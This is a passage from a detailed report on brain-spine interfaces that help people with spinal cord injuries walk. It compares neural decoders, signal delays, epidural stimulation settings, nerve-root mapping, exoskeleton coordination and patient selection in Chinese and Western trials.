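The signals were also stable. One model still gave him control of six joints after a gap of two months, and the team recalibrated only when he or his physiotherapists wanted it. Stability matters for any implant meant for home use, where no engineer is present to retrain the decoder every day. These results come from one man who had some surviving connections across his injury. His later recovery with the device off is a separate question from how well the decoder worked.

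Lorach and colleagues suggested that a single low-power chip could eventually control both the brain and spinal implants and calibrate itself. Fudan's planned device is based on much the same idea. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a move across the wider field from fixed features towards adaptive machine learning and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The Lausanne decoder was already adaptive, but linear. The most detailed recent work on walking also relies on fairly simple statistics.

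### Walking and artificial sensation in California

That work comes from the University of California, Irvine, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), with hospitals in the Los Angeles area. The participants had epilepsy and could move their legs. Surgeons had placed electrodes under the dura to find the source of their seizures, and the patients agreed to take part in experiments during the weeks the electrodes were in place.

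In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues recorded two people on a treadmill who stood still or walked at three speeds. The decoder first separated walking from standing, then estimated the step rate from bursts of gamma power. It distinguished walking from standing correctly 99.8% of the time over more than 16 minutes of data, and the correlation between the estimated and true step rates was 0.934 (1 would be a perfect match). The team trained the decoder on one half of each recording and tested it on the other half afterwards, so nobody used it to control a device. The result still shows that signals from the surface of a healthy brain's leg area carry information about speed as well as about starting and stopping.

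Lim and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test with one participant, a 50-year-old woman. She had two grids of 64 electrodes between the halves of her brain for 19 days. The system used 15 of the electrodes and two frequency bands, 30 to 50 hertz and 80 to 160 hertz. It left out the lower bands because hers contained frequent bursts unrelated to movement. Training took five minutes, during which she alternated ten seconds of stepping movements with ten seconds of rest.

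She made these movements sitting up in a hospital bed. For safety, an experimenter wore the exoskeleton, which she watched through a camera. The study therefore does not reach any rung of the ladder, because she did not walk herself. When the decoder detected movement, a small motor pressed the exoskeleton's step button. The decoder had only two states, "move" and "idle", and the exoskeleton alternated the legs by itself.

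Over ten runs, the correlation between the instructions and the decoded state was 0.92, with a lag of 3.5 seconds. As in Lausanne, the calculation first shifted the signals in time to their best match, so the 0.92 does not reflect the lag. The instructions changed every five seconds, according to the team's 2025 preprint, so a typical "move" instruction was more than half over before the decoded state matched it.

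The pulses to her sensory cortex made her feel tingling in the back of her lower leg. Each swing of the exoskeleton's leg triggered the feeling on the same side. To test this, an experimenter took between two and eight steps out of her sight and hearing, and she counted them from the tingling alone. She was right in all 14 trials for the right leg and in 12 of 14 for the left. In a second test, she had to identify whether a pulse was meant for the left leg, the right leg or neither, and she was correct 84%, 96% and 100% of the time.

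The sensation did not improve the decoding. With it switched off, the correlation was 0.93. She could see the exoskeleton and had normal feeling in her own legs, so she had little need of the extra sensation. Someone who cannot feel the floor might benefit more, but the experiment did not test that. The pulses also disturb the recording, and the system had to stop decoding whenever a leg was swinging. This did little harm here because the exoskeleton could not change course mid-step anyway. A brain-spine interface that adjusts the muscles throughout the step would have to decode without such gaps.

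Electrode placement seems to have mattered. The same group's earlier system, with electrodes on the outer surface of the brain, reached a correlation of 0.80. Lim and colleagues add that systems recording from there did worse than one of their own that used only EEG.

It is still uncertain how well these results carry over to paralysed people. The woman's brain was sending commands to working legs and receiving feeling from them, and the leg area may respond differently after years of paralysis. Encouragingly, the Lausanne participant still produced usable signals ten years after his injury. The Irvine group has permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to begin a study in people with spinal cord injuries.

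### What scalp recordings can decode

Some of the most relevant evidence for the Chinese EEG systems comes from Italy, where Toni and colleagues recorded four people with spinal cord injuries as they tried to bend a hip or straighten a knee. Two had AIS grade A injuries, one grade B and one grade C. Each took part in four sessions, without feedback on the decoder's performance.

Decoding generally distinguished attempts from rest for the grade C participant and one of the grade A participants. For the other two, accuracy was no better than chance in several sessions. The team considers its better sessions comparable to earlier EEG studies, where accuracy was generally 63% to 75% in people with complete injuries and 75% to 85% in healthy people.

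Telling left from right was much harder. When the decoder used a single window, only the grade C participant's results beat chance in more than one session. For the others, accuracy stayed below 60% even in the sessions that beat chance, which was 50%. A decoder for left, right and rest together could separate the two legs in three of the grade C participant's four sessions and in nobody else's. Hip and knee were harder still to tell apart. One reason is that the two leg areas lie so close together that their signals overlap at the scalp.

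Combining several windows roughly doubled the number of sessions in which the decoder could separate left from right. If the errors are independent, a decoder that is right 75% of the time on one window is right about 84% of the time when it takes the majority of three, but it needs three times as long. Toni and colleagues conclude that about one second of signal is enough to detect an attempt, though accuracy levelled off after anywhere from half a second in the easiest participant to three seconds in the hardest.

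Practice may also improve control. Lim and colleagues cite the case of a man with a spinal cord injury who used EEG to control a system that stimulated his leg muscles. He had little control at first but controlled it very well after 21 weeks. The Italian participants had no such training, so their results are probably a low estimate of what EEG can do.

Walking in an exoskeleton also disturbs the EEG signal, because each step shakes the wearer's head and cables. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies which decoded leg movements from slow EEG waves may have partly decoded these disturbances, since the waves had the same frequency as the stride. Such a decoder would seem to work well while the person was walking but fail when they were standing still and wanted to start.

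These findings suit the scalp systems in Wuhan and Hangzhou, where the exoskeleton mainly needs a signal to start. Toni and colleagues recommend a similar use, in which EEG triggers a prepared sequence instead of controlling each moment of it. The findings also add to the doubts about the claim that EEG regulates gait rhythm and stride length at Shanghai Tongji Hospital. Wang and colleagues did decode step rates, but they used electrodes placed on the brains of people who could walk.

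### How long the delay is

Several delays add up between an intention and a step. The window has to fill with new data, the smoothing has to accumulate evidence, the command has to reach the device, and the muscles or motors have to respond. Published figures cover different parts of this chain:

| System | What the figure covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lausanne (Lorach and colleagues) | The decoder, in the test with seven states | 1.1 seconds |
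| Lausanne | Changing the settings of the stimulator | About 0.1 seconds |
| Irvine and Caltech (Lim and colleagues) | From the instruction to the decoded state, without the exoskeleton | 2.2 seconds |
| Irvine and Caltech | The same, while controlling the exoskeleton | 3.5 seconds |
| Fudan | From the brain's command to the action | In the order of hundreds of milliseconds |

Jia Fumin gave the Fudan figure to China Daily for Zhou (2025), *Four paralyzed men in China undergo breakthrough surgery*. Jia said the team had seen this delay in patients and wanted to make it almost indistinguishable from a healthy person's. According to the university's newspaper, a healthy reaction time is about 200 milliseconds.

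Fudan's reported delay is several times shorter than the others, but the figures are hard to compare. The Californian delays start from an instruction on a screen, so they include the woman's reaction time, which a delay measured from the brain's command would leave out. Jia did not say how the team identified the moment of the command, or whether the "action" was the first pulse, the first muscle contraction or the movement of the leg.

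A delay of a few hundred milliseconds is technically plausible with electrodes inside the brain. It would allow a short window and two or three updates, with little smoothing. Whether so little smoothing is safe depends on how clear the signals are, so the delay is hard to judge without the rate of false steps at the same setting. The Lausanne participant found his control natural with a slower decoder. In an earlier arrangement, motion sensors on his feet triggered the stimulation, and it bothered him that the stimulation often came at a different moment from the one he intended.

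### What the Chinese teams have disclosed

Fudan's team has mainly described what its decoder is supposed to achieve. According to 复旦大学, it is a "lightweight" AI model that is fast and accurate and needs little computing power, and the team took almost three years to decode intentions in real time. One difficulty the article reports is that the brain signals for lifting a leg differ between sitting and standing. A model trained on a patient in bed may therefore need new data once the patient stands up. Staff record brain signals, muscle activity and gait every day during training and use them to refine the team's computer models.

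"Lightweight" could describe a compact neural network or a linear decoder such as the Lausanne gate. With seven states and 7,680 features, that gate needs about 54,000 multiplications per window, or roughly half a million a second, excluding feature extraction. This is a small load for a modern chip. The Californian system did all its decoding on three simple microcontrollers.

Fudan's planned implant would decode signals inside the body, but the first four patients probably did not receive it, so their signals may have been decoded externally. Zhou, however, citing the researchers, writes that surgeons implanted an integrated chip in all four. In October 2024, before the first operation, the university's newspaper described decoding inside the body and a speed on the order of a hundred milliseconds as design goals. Some of the features that later stories attribute to the system may therefore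 have started as goals.

The team uses algorithms for several tasks, which makes it harder to tell what "AI" refers to. Fudan University's *Fudan’s AI Empowered BSI Enables Paralyzed Patients to Walk* (2025) credits AI with helping to build the connection between brain and spinal cord but describes no method. Other accounts mention algorithms that reconstruct the spinal nerve roots from scans, track the patient's gait and help to choose the stimulation. The team has released its nerve-root data and models, so outsiders can examine that part of the work. Its public accounts do not give the decoder's model type, features, amount of training data or error rate, or the number of recording contacts on the two brain electrodes.

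Descriptions of the training sessions do not fill the gap. The university's newspaper article opens with a session in which staff count down from three and tell the patient which leg to lift. Training with cues is sensible, and the Lausanne group also began that way, but success on cue is weak evidence of how often the decoder would move a leg while the patient was standing and chatting. In December 2025 Jia told Fudan University that "we still know very little" about decoding movement from the brain.

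The scalp systems are described in even less detail. The Wuhan company gives a 70% threshold as an example, but this is a setting rather than a result. Raising the threshold would reduce false starts but make the patient wait longer. The company reports neither the rate of false starts nor the waiting time in its account of the treatment.

Xuanwu Hospital's patent, by Duan and colleagues, describes more of the sequence. Its controller filters the signals twice, removes artefacts (signals that do not come from the brain) and extracts features before it estimates the intended movement. These steps are standard, and the patent's claims do not specify the frequency bands, the window length or the classifier. They also do not specify how the controller estimates the strength of a movement, which is the most ambitious part of the design. The Lausanne decoder for walking did not estimate strength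 separately.

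## Turning a decoded intention into a step

A decoded command such as "left step" contains no instructions for individual muscles, so the stimulator in a brain-spine interface has to turn it into pulses at the right places and times. If the patient also wears an exoskeleton, its motors have to be coordinated with those pulses.

### How pulses over the spine move a leg

Each spinal nerve joins the cord through two roots. The dorsal root, at the back, carries sensory signals in, and the ventral root, at the front, carries commands out to the muscles. Epidural electrodes lie behind the cord, close to the dorsal roots, so their pulses mainly excite sensory fibres. The thickest fibres, which normally signal how far and how fast a muscle is stretching, respond first. Inside the cord they connect to motor neurons, some directly and some through other nerve cells, and the motor neurons make the muscle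 contract.

A motor neuron fires when enough excitation reaches it at once. A strong stimulation pulse can supply all of it, so the muscle contracts even if the person is not trying to move. A weaker pulse only brings the neuron closer to firing. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* (Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from human muscle recordings, monkeys and computer models that weaker pulses make motor neurons fire only when a command from the brain is also arriving. The two effects multiply instead of adding up, so weak stimulation produces no voluntary movement if no command gets through.

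A brain-spine interface that uses strong pulses could move the legs of a person whose injury blocked every command, because the decoder's output would determine when the muscles contracted. If the pulses were weak, the decoder would only time the assistance, and the movement would still depend on surviving fibres. Neither Fudan nor Xuanwu has said publicly whether its settings make a resting muscle contract.

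The range of settings that can turn a weak command into movement differs between people and narrows as the injury becomes more severe. Still, Redacción Médica's *Una interfaz digital cerebro-médula devuelve el movimiento voluntario a 3 personas* (2026) reports a study in the journal *Med* in which a brain-spine interface restored voluntary movement to three people with no motor function below the injury. The article calls it a proof of concept, not yet a treatment.

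### The four main settings

Specialists adjust the stimulation through four main settings. The ranges below come from the review by Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues:

| Setting | What it means | Range reported |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode position | The part of the cord under the active contacts | For walking, vertebrae T11 to L1, which cover roughly segments L1 to S2 |
| Amplitude | The strength of each pulse | 0.1–15 milliamperes or 0.1–40 volts, across 64 studies of all uses after spinal cord injury |
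| Frequency | The number of pulses per second | For walking, 15–50 hertz if the settings stay fixed; about 20–120 if they change during the step |
| Pulse width | The duration of each pulse | For walking, 210–450 microseconds if the settings stay fixed; about 500 if they change during the step |

These ranges describe what small studies have used. Researchers have almost never compared different doses systematically, so nobody knows which values are best.

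A typical electrode for the legs is a flat paddle with 16 contacts. Specialists can switch individual contacts on or off after surgery, which moves the stimulation without moving the paddle. For its brain-interface trial, Xuanwu Hospital planned to place a paddle with columns of five, six and five contacts at vertebrae T11 to L2. Placement is harder when the injury is low, because the damage is close to the circuits the electrode has to reach. Duan (2024), a neurosurgeon at Xuanwu, reported on a 16-year-old with a complete injury at T12 and limp legs, who received an electrode at T11 to L1.

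Results in volts are hard to compare with results in milliamperes because the current produced by a given voltage depends on the resistance of the tissue and the electrode. By Ohm's law, 3 volts drives 6 milliamperes through 500 ohms but 3 milliamperes through 1,000 ohms. The resistance varies between people and changes after the operation.

Amplitude and pulse width also have to be read together. The charge in a simple rectangular pulse is

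*Q* = *I* × *w*

where *I* is the current and *w* the pulse width. At 5 milliamperes, a pulse of 210 microseconds delivers 1.05 microcoulombs, and one of 450 microseconds delivers 2.25. Even some of the best-known studies of standing and walking leave out the pulse width, so other teams cannot reproduce the dose.

Pulse width also affects which fibres respond. A common approximation for the current needed to excite a fibre is

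*I* = *I*₀ × (1 + *c* / *w*)

where *I*₀ is the current needed with a very long pulse and *c* is a time constant, which is longer in thin fibres. Suppose that *c* is 200 microseconds for a thick fibre and 500 for a thin one. With pulses of 200 microseconds, the thick fibre needs 2 times its *I*₀ and the thin fibre 3.5 times. With pulses of 500 microseconds, the figures are 1.4 and 2. Short pulses therefore make it easier to excite the thick fibres alone, but they need more current.

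Different stimulation frequencies can favour different movements. In the Lausanne group's walking programmes, about 40 to 120 hertz favoured bending the whole leg, while 20 to 30 hertz favoured the muscles that straighten the knee and point the foot. Because the settings change within each step, it makes little sense to speak of a single best frequency for walking.

### One left step and one right step

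Continuous stimulation keeps the same contacts and settings throughout the movement. Spatiotemporal stimulation changes them so that each group of muscles contracts at the right point in the step. A preset clock or sensors that track the leg's position can time these changes. In a brain-spine interface, the decoded intention starts or adjusts the changes.

In *MRI-Based Modeling of the Lumbosacral Spine for Epidural Electrical Stimulation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the Fudan team's targets. They simulated four basic actions: bending the hip and straightening the knee on each side. They target the left L1 root to bend the left hip through the iliopsoas, the main muscle that lifts the thigh. The iliopsoas receives fibres from more than one root, which is why ASIA's examination can assign hip bending to L2.

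The Fudan team has not published the timing of its sequence. The table below shows a possible sequence based on Fudan's hip target and the maps of healthy walking by Avaltroni and colleagues. It assumes that a left and a right step together take two seconds.

| Time | Left leg | Right leg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s: left step begins | L1: the iliopsoas lifts the thigh | L2–L4: the front of the thigh keeps the knee straight under the body's weight |
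| 0.7 s | L2–L4: the front of the thigh straightens the knee for landing | S1–S2: the calf pushes the body forward |
| 1.0 s: right step begins | L2–L4: the front of the thigh keeps the knee straight under the body's weight | L1: the iliopsoas lifts the thigh |
| 1.7 s | S1–S2: the calf pushes the body forward | L2–L4: the front of the thigh straightens the knee for landing |

At 40 hertz, the left L1 root would receive 28 pulses in the first 0.7 seconds. The right leg needs stimulation at the same time because it must hold the body up during a left step. Fudan's four simulated actions don't include a push from the calf, so a patient using only those four could lift and place the feet but would need another way to move the body forward, such as leaning on a frame.

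Changing the stimulation during the step may also protect the patient's sense of where the legs are. An artificial pulse travels along a sensory fibre in both directions and can cancel a natural signal it meets. Human experiments have shown that continuous stimulation can temporarily abolish this sense. Short bursts, and patterns that vary where and when the stimulation is delivered, reduce the problem. The same cancellation did not appear in rats, so animal tests could easily miss it.

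It is less clear that walking requires spatiotemporal stimulation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An open-access lumbosacral spine MRI dataset*, write that constant stimulation alone has proved insufficient for restoring walking. Yet they also cite a study in which two of four people with no motor function below the injury walked over ground after continuous stimulation and intense training. The two statements may be compatible, since the stimulation was combined with 81 to 278 training sessions. Spatiotemporal stimulation has worked much faster, enabling three people with complete paralysis to stand and walk within a day, according to Gadot and Lu. Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues point out that people with little remaining sensation have less to lose from continuous stimulation. They found no controlled comparison of the two methods with matched training, and they note that researchers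 on both sides have declared interests in devices.

### How Fudan maps the nerve roots

To stimulate L1 without also stimulating L3, surgeons need to know where each root lies in that patient. The Fudan team's method for locating the roots is one of the best documented parts of the Chinese trials. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues scanned 14 healthy adults (12 men and two women, average age 23) with three kinds of MRI. The first showed the outline of the cord, the second showed the ganglia (small swellings on the dorsal roots), and the third showed the roots themselves as black dots in the bright fluid around the cord. The third scan took almost half an hour, and a full session took about an hour.

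Two trained annotators then followed each root from L1 to S2 through successive images. They identified the roots by position, because in any slice the roots nearest the centre of the cord belong to the lowest segments. The team averaged the two sets of markings. A script turned the result into a three-dimensional model, and staff corrected places where the modelled roots intersected.

The annotators agreed closely on L1, which mainly guides the placement of the paddle, and less closely towards S2, where the roots crowd together. The team argues that the differences are acceptable because they are smaller than the 10-millimetre width of a common paddle. This standard seems too generous, because the paddle has three columns of contacts within that width, and an error of a few millimetres could lead the team to choose the wrong column.

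The team then uses the model to predict which contacts will stimulate which root, using finite-element simulation, which divides the tissue into many small pieces and calculates the electric field in each. The team compares combinations of contacts to look for one that produces a strong field at the left L1 root and a weak field elsewhere. Liu and colleagues (2026) report that one combination was better at selecting this root. They hope that such simulations will replace some of the slow manual adjustment during surgery, but they do not report testing whether the predicted contacts moved the intended muscle in a patient.

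It is also uncertain how well models of healthy students represent people with injuries. The team scanned one patient, a 33-year-old man with an AIS grade B injury at T8, and saw no clear difference in the shape of his cord, but acknowledges that one patient is too few for a statistical test. It also cites a study in which the cord's cross-section was 11.2% smaller in patients with cord injuries in the neck than in healthy people. That study measured the cord at the top of the neck, above the injuries, so it gives little information about the lumbar cord below an injury.

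The accounts differ on how much of this work uses AI. In October 2024, the university's newspaper described an automated reconstruction model built from manual labels, which sounds like machine learning. But in the paper published that month, people traced the roots by hand and an ordinary script assembled the model. Both the paper and the 2026 article present machine learning as a future use of the data. The team may since have trained a machine-learning model for its patients, because 陈 and 栾 also mention an automatic reconstruction algorithm.

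*An implantable system to restore hemodynamic stability after spinal cord injury*, a study of stimulation for controlling blood pressure, used a neural network trained on labelled scans from 12 healthy people and tested on scans from three more. The network's overlap with the labels, where 100 is a perfect match, was about 91 for the cord's white matter but only 72 for the roots, and the researchers corrected its output by hand where necessary. Thin roots are hard for a network to trace, so a fully automatic version of Fudan's method would need careful checking.

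Manual tracing also works in people with injuries. In *Neuroanatomical mapping of the lumbosacral spinal cord* (Mesbah, Herrity and colleagues, 2022), an expert traced the roots from where they left the spine back to where they joined the cord. The expert did not know how well each participant could move, so this could not influence the maps.

Fudan's researchers also want to adjust the stimulation in real time when the patient's leg does not move as planned. According to the university's newspaper, they recorded healthy and abnormal walking with infrared cameras, muscle sensors, motion sensors and pressure mats, and built algorithms that track a person's gait. This feedback would add information about how the leg actually moved, which the brain signal does not contain.

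### Adding an exoskeleton

Capital Medical University's *Rehabilitation Combining Spatiotemporal Spinal Cord Stimulation and Real-time Triggering Exoskeleton*, the registration of an earlier Xuanwu trial without a brain interface, explains the separate roles of stimulation and the exoskeleton. Stimulation activates the circuits and muscles, while the exoskeleton supports and guides the leg. The movement produces sensory signals that return to the spinal cord, which the registration describes as completing a loop between movement and sensation.

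That loop works only if the sensory fibres can carry natural signals. When the exoskeleton bends a knee, the stretching muscles send signals through the same thick fibres that the stimulator excites. If continuous stimulation cancels those signals, the patient loses part of the exoskeleton's benefit, which is a good reason to combine an exoskeleton with spatiotemporal stimulation, as Xuanwu does.

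In the earlier trial, staff monitor electrical responses during surgery and adjust the stimulation accordingly. After surgery, they test how well the patient tolerates the stimulation settings, combine those settings into a sequence and check that the stimulator and exoskeleton start together. Xuanwu Hospital's later trial adds the brain implant in two stages. Staff first calibrate the decoded intention so that it triggers the right stimulation, then match the pulses to the exoskeleton's gait. This order lets them tell whether a fault comes from the decoding or the exoskeleton.

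The exoskeleton and the stimulator have to be synchronized to the same phase of the step. If the motors bend the knee while the stimulator is still activating the muscle that straightens it, the muscle works against the frame. The preset intervals in the hospital's patent address this. At Shanghai Tongji Hospital, both devices receive the command at once, but a motor and a muscle take different times to respond. If the data the exoskeleton receives from the stimulation mark the start and end of each burst, it could use them to correct for the difference, but City News Service does not specify what the data contain.

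A powered exoskeleton can complete the step even if the stimulation does nothing, so it is hard to tell from a video how much each device contributes. One way to find out would be to measure the force from the motors with the stimulator on and off, since they would need to supply less if the muscles were helping. Neither hospital has published this comparison in its accounts of the combined system.

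### Feedback from the muscles at Zhejiang University

A team at Zhejiang University and its Second Affiliated Hospital in Hangzhou, which is separate from Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital, has built a spinal system that does not record from the brain. Zhejiang University's *Once paralyzed, 61-year-old man walks again* (2025) describes a 16-contact electrode at the lower spine and a matchbox-sized stimulator in the abdomen. The patient charges the stimulator through the skin, and one charge lasts more than a week.

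A wireless sensor records the electrical activity of the leg muscles (electromyography, or EMG), and software uses it to adjust the frequency and intensity of the stimulation while the patient walks. The developers call the system "closed-loop" because the result of the stimulation influences the next pulses. The controlling signal comes from below the injury, not from above it as in a brain-spine interface.

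The university writes that brain, body and machine communicate continuously, but the brain can take part only through the patient's own surviving nerves. If some of the command crosses the injury, the stimulation can strengthen its effect, and the sensor can detect the resulting muscle activity. If nothing crosses, the software cannot directly detect that the patient wants to move. In the Chinese review *脊髓损伤后运动功能重建*, Liu, Gao and colleagues likewise criticize systems controlled by feedback from the body for being unable to respond in real time to the brain's intention.

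Muscle signals are also ambiguous because they can come from the patient's effort, from the stimulation itself or from a spasm. A rule that increased stimulation whenever a muscle became active could make a spasm worse. The university does not explain in its public account how the software tells these causes apart.

吴, 章 and 鲁 (2026) report in *成果不断落地临床，20余位脊髓损伤患者重新“动起来”* that more than 20 people have received the system. Xu Kedi, a biomedical engineer on the team, told them that each patient needs a different combination of settings and that the team uses AI to adjust these in real time. Engineers still play a large part in this. For one patient, a ten-year-old girl, they read the device's data and adjusted its settings every day. Xu did not describe the algorithm, so "AI" could mean anything from a simple feedback rule to a trained model.

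This approach avoids brain surgery and the need for a decoder. It suits people with enough surviving connections to produce some muscle activity. A brain-spine interface is more useful for people who can imagine or attempt a step but produce little muscle activity below the injury.

### How a step can go wrong

Stimulation can reach the wrong muscles because neighbouring roots lie close together. A higher amplitude or a longer pulse activates more nerve fibres. If pulses meant to lift the thigh activate the muscles at the front of the thigh too strongly, the knee stays straight and the foot may catch on the floor. Electrodes in the same nominal position can activate different muscles in different people, so surgeons commonly send test pulses during the operation and record which muscles respond.

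A paddle may also be slightly away from its recorded position. Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues describe a study that reconstructed electrode positions from MRI and found that the paddles did not always cover the intended segments. Even a small shift after surgery changed how the muscles responded and worked together. Staff can compensate by choosing other contacts if some still lie over the right roots. Growth adds to the problem in children. 吴 and colleagues report that the Hangzhou surgeons adapted how they positioned and fixed the girl's electrode to leave room for her to grow.

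Spasms are harder to solve by moving the stimulation, because the frequencies that help movement can provoke them in some people. Researchers have tried combining stimulation at 30 to 60 hertz for movement with stimulation at about 1,200 hertz to calm overactive muscles. The evidence comes from a few small studies, and it is unclear whether the fast pulses block sensory fibres or strengthen the spinal cord's own inhibition. However, Jin and Yang report that the muscle tone of a patient receiving stimulation at Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital fell markedly within half a month. She was also training with an exoskeleton, so the stimulation may not have been the only cause.

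A stimulation setting that works at first can fail later in the same session, because muscles that have been idle for years tire quickly and the same pulses then produce less force. Increasing the amplitude may restore some of the force but can also activate neighbouring muscles. An exoskeleton can take over part of the load, while a patient who relies on muscles alone has to rest or put more weight on the arms. Muscle sensors could in principle detect fatigue, which is one advantage of Zhejiang University's approach.

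Timing errors matter more as walking gets faster. A delay of 0.3 seconds takes up 15% of a two-second gait cycle but 30% of a one-second cycle. If the whole sequence starts late, the patient can wait for it. A delay in only one part is more dangerous because, for example, the left leg may begin to swing before the right knee is ready to bear weight.

The stimulation may also continue after the patient has decided to stop, because the smoothing that prevents false starts also delays stopping. In the worked example of the hidden Markov model, the decoder needed three windows to recognise a left step and would need three more to recognise a return to rest. With a new window every 100 milliseconds, the stimulation would continue for at least 0.3 seconds, or 12 more pulses at 40 hertz. A system that always completes a preset sequence could continue for most of a second, and an exoskeleton may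 have to finish the step because stopping with one foot in the air would be dangerous.

A time limit on each burst and a manual stop button would reduce the risk, but the patient still needs something to hold on to. The Chinese teams have not published how long their stimulation continues after the patient stops intending to move. Xuanwu registered measures of synchronisation among the main outcomes of its three-person trial, so its results may include this figure.

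## Selecting and training patients

Xuanwu Hospital has published the most detailed plan for a Chinese trial of this kind. The trial, registered as NCT06939660, combines a brain implant, a spinal stimulator and an exoskeleton. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *BCI-Assisted SCS-EXS for Gait Optimization (BASEGO)*, a copy of the registry entry, shows that the hospital plans to treat three people, all with the full system and with no comparison group. The trial mainly tests whether the system is safe and technically workable. Improvements in movement and quality of life are secondary outcomes.

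The trial started on 23 April 2025 and is due to end on 30 April 2027. Xuanwu Hospital expected to finish collecting data on the main outcomes by 1 May 2026. It last updated the trial's registry entry on 20 May 2025, the month of the first operation, and the entry still lists the trial as recruiting. Published accounts describe only the first patient. Because each participant trains for a year, the third participant would have needed surgery by about the end of April 2026 for the trial to finish on time.

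Some copies of the entry leave out a third industrial partner, Hangzhou RoboCT Technology Development, which presumably supplied the exoskeleton.

### The eligibility rules

The trial accepts people aged 14 to 65 whose spinal cord injury came from an accident, inflammation, a tumour, a vascular disease or medical treatment. The registration gives no reasons for its rules, but most are easy to infer:

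| Rule | Probable reason |
|---|---|
| Injury at least six months old | Early recovery could look like an effect of the device |
| At least a month of rehabilitation, three hours or more a day, and no significant gain in movement in the past two months | Ordinary treatment has had a chance to work and seems to have stopped helping |
| AIS grade A, B or C | People with grade D have less to gain from the surgery |
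| Secondary education and at least 22 points out of 30 on a short test of memory and thinking | Participants have to understand the risks and imagine movements on instruction |
| No more than half of the brain's movement and language areas damaged | The decoder needs normal signals, and the patient needs to follow instructions |
| No stroke, stiff joints or other condition that affects the legs | These would limit walking even if the system worked |
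| No pacemaker or other active implant, except a spinal stimulator or BCI | The devices could interfere with one another |
| No serious heart disease, clotting problem or recent severe infection | These make surgery more dangerous |
| Able to complete at least 12 months of training and follow-up | The trial has only three participants, so one withdrawal would cost a third of the data |

The six-month rule fits the usual course of recovery. *植入脑机接口一年后* (健闻咨询, 2026), a feature on people with implants for hand movement, reports that recovery is usually fastest in the first half-year. Two months without progress is fairly short, so the rule does not completely exclude late natural recovery. This is less of a concern for the first patient, who was injured about five years earlier.

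The hospital also excludes people with depression above a set score, other mental disorders or poor compliance, and it considers whether relatives and caregivers will cooperate. These rules make participants more likely to finish a demanding programme, but they also exclude people who may need help just as much.

The registration excludes patients with peripheral nerve disease, but it does not require a test showing that the nerve cells and roots below the injury still work. Such a test would be useful because spinal stimulation depends on them. Surgeons may check this during the clinical assessment.

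### What other teams have registered

The public accounts of the Fudan and Tongji walking trials give no registration number or planned sample size. CGTN (2025) reported that the Fudan trial tests whether spinal stimulation can safely and effectively restore movement, and that it is led by Wang Xin and Ding Jing of Zhongshan Hospital and Jia Fumin of Fudan. In March 2025, Fudan's newspaper wrote that the team was preparing a trial to support approval of its product. By late September 2026, 陈 and 栾 still reported four patients, and the team was planning further work at several hospitals.

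Fudan's Huashan Hospital, which performed the fourth operation, has a registered BCI trial, but it is not a walking trial. According to BCI Marketplace, a website that lists such trials, it is for people aged 18 to 65 with neck injuries and measures how well they can control a device with their brain signals.

Zhejiang University's Second Affiliated Hospital has registered a trial of spinal stimulation without a brain interface. DecenTrialz's *Epidural Electrical Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* lists a planned enrollment of ten people aged 16 to 60, with AIS grades B to D. Excluding grade A makes sense for a system that adjusts itself to the patient's remaining muscle activity, but the hospital's results will have little bearing on the people with complete injuries whom Xuanwu accepts.

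### From hundreds of applicants to a few patients

Xuanwu has 300 to 400 people with spinal cord injuries in its trial database. Zhang and Liu report that only about ten of them, roughly 3%, can finally enrol. Staff first check basic data, then interview candidates by video, examine them in detail at the clinic and discuss the risks and benefits with them. The ten places probably cover several BCI trials, since the walking trial has only three. Some of the other candidates may have been medically suitable but declined after discussing the risks and benefits.

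Fudan was similarly selective. More than 300 people answered its first public call, and the team, which accepts only adults, chose patients by age, medical condition and mental health, among other criteria. Fudan University reports that all those chosen were men born in the 1990s, so they were roughly 25 to 35 at surgery.

At Beijing's Tiantan Hospital, the neurosurgeon Yang Yi assessed more than 800 people for BCI trials from March 2025, and only one had received an implant when Sixth Tone's *In China’s Brain-Computer Clinics, a Long Wait for a Second Chance* appeared. Yang compared the process to "selecting astronauts". Her clinic's trials mainly accept people paralysed by a stroke within the previous two years, so this figure doesn't indicate the odds of being accepted into a walking trial. After the medical screening, Tiantan tests candidates' EEG signals and then how well a decoder can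 read them. Because everyone who passes already has signals that the decoder can read, high decoding accuracy reported later would partly reflect how the patients were selected.

Patients also select themselves. On Douyin, China's version of TikTok, the first Xuanwu patient saw a video of a paralysed man lifting bricks and dumbbells after receiving a BCI. He had his brother take his scans to the hospital. When a doctor phoned to offer him a place, he and his wife set off within about an hour on a 1,500-kilometre drive to Beijing. Few candidates have that much determination and a family free to leave at once.

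These trials therefore show what the systems can do in people chosen partly for their chances of success. Wang Yihe, a neurosurgeon at Xuanwu, told 健闻咨询 that patients with milder injuries, better cognition and more willingness to cooperate had recovered better. Wang's team had by then implanted each of two kinds of BCI in nine people, mostly to restore hand movement. The walking trial also screens for two of these three factors. Wang added that doctors do not yet agree on who benefits.

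Results from so few patients would be unreliable even if the team had chosen them at random. If a complication affects one person in five, the chance that none of three participants has it is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A treatment that works in only half of all patients would still succeed in all four participants in about one trial in 16. The Fudan results give no direct evidence about older people or women.

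### From surgery to walking aids

After surgery and calibration, Xuanwu's participants train for 60 minutes a day, five days a week, for a year, while staff adjust the stimulation and the exoskeleton's support. Doctors assess them after 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months.

The first patient began training less than three weeks after his operation. He told Zhang and Liu that the stimulation let him feel his legs for the first time since the accident, "as if the nerves had connected". He then had to learn to produce a usable command, and many of his early attempts failed. If his attention wandered, the leg might not move, so he tried to clear his mind of everything else.

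By the third month, he could take three steps in a row. He was still training in the exoskeleton, so this is the third rung of the ladder. Taking consecutive steps is much harder than taking single ones. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, independent of the others, he would have managed three in a row only one time in eight. To do it half the time, he would have needed a success rate of about 79% per step. The account does not give his actual rate.

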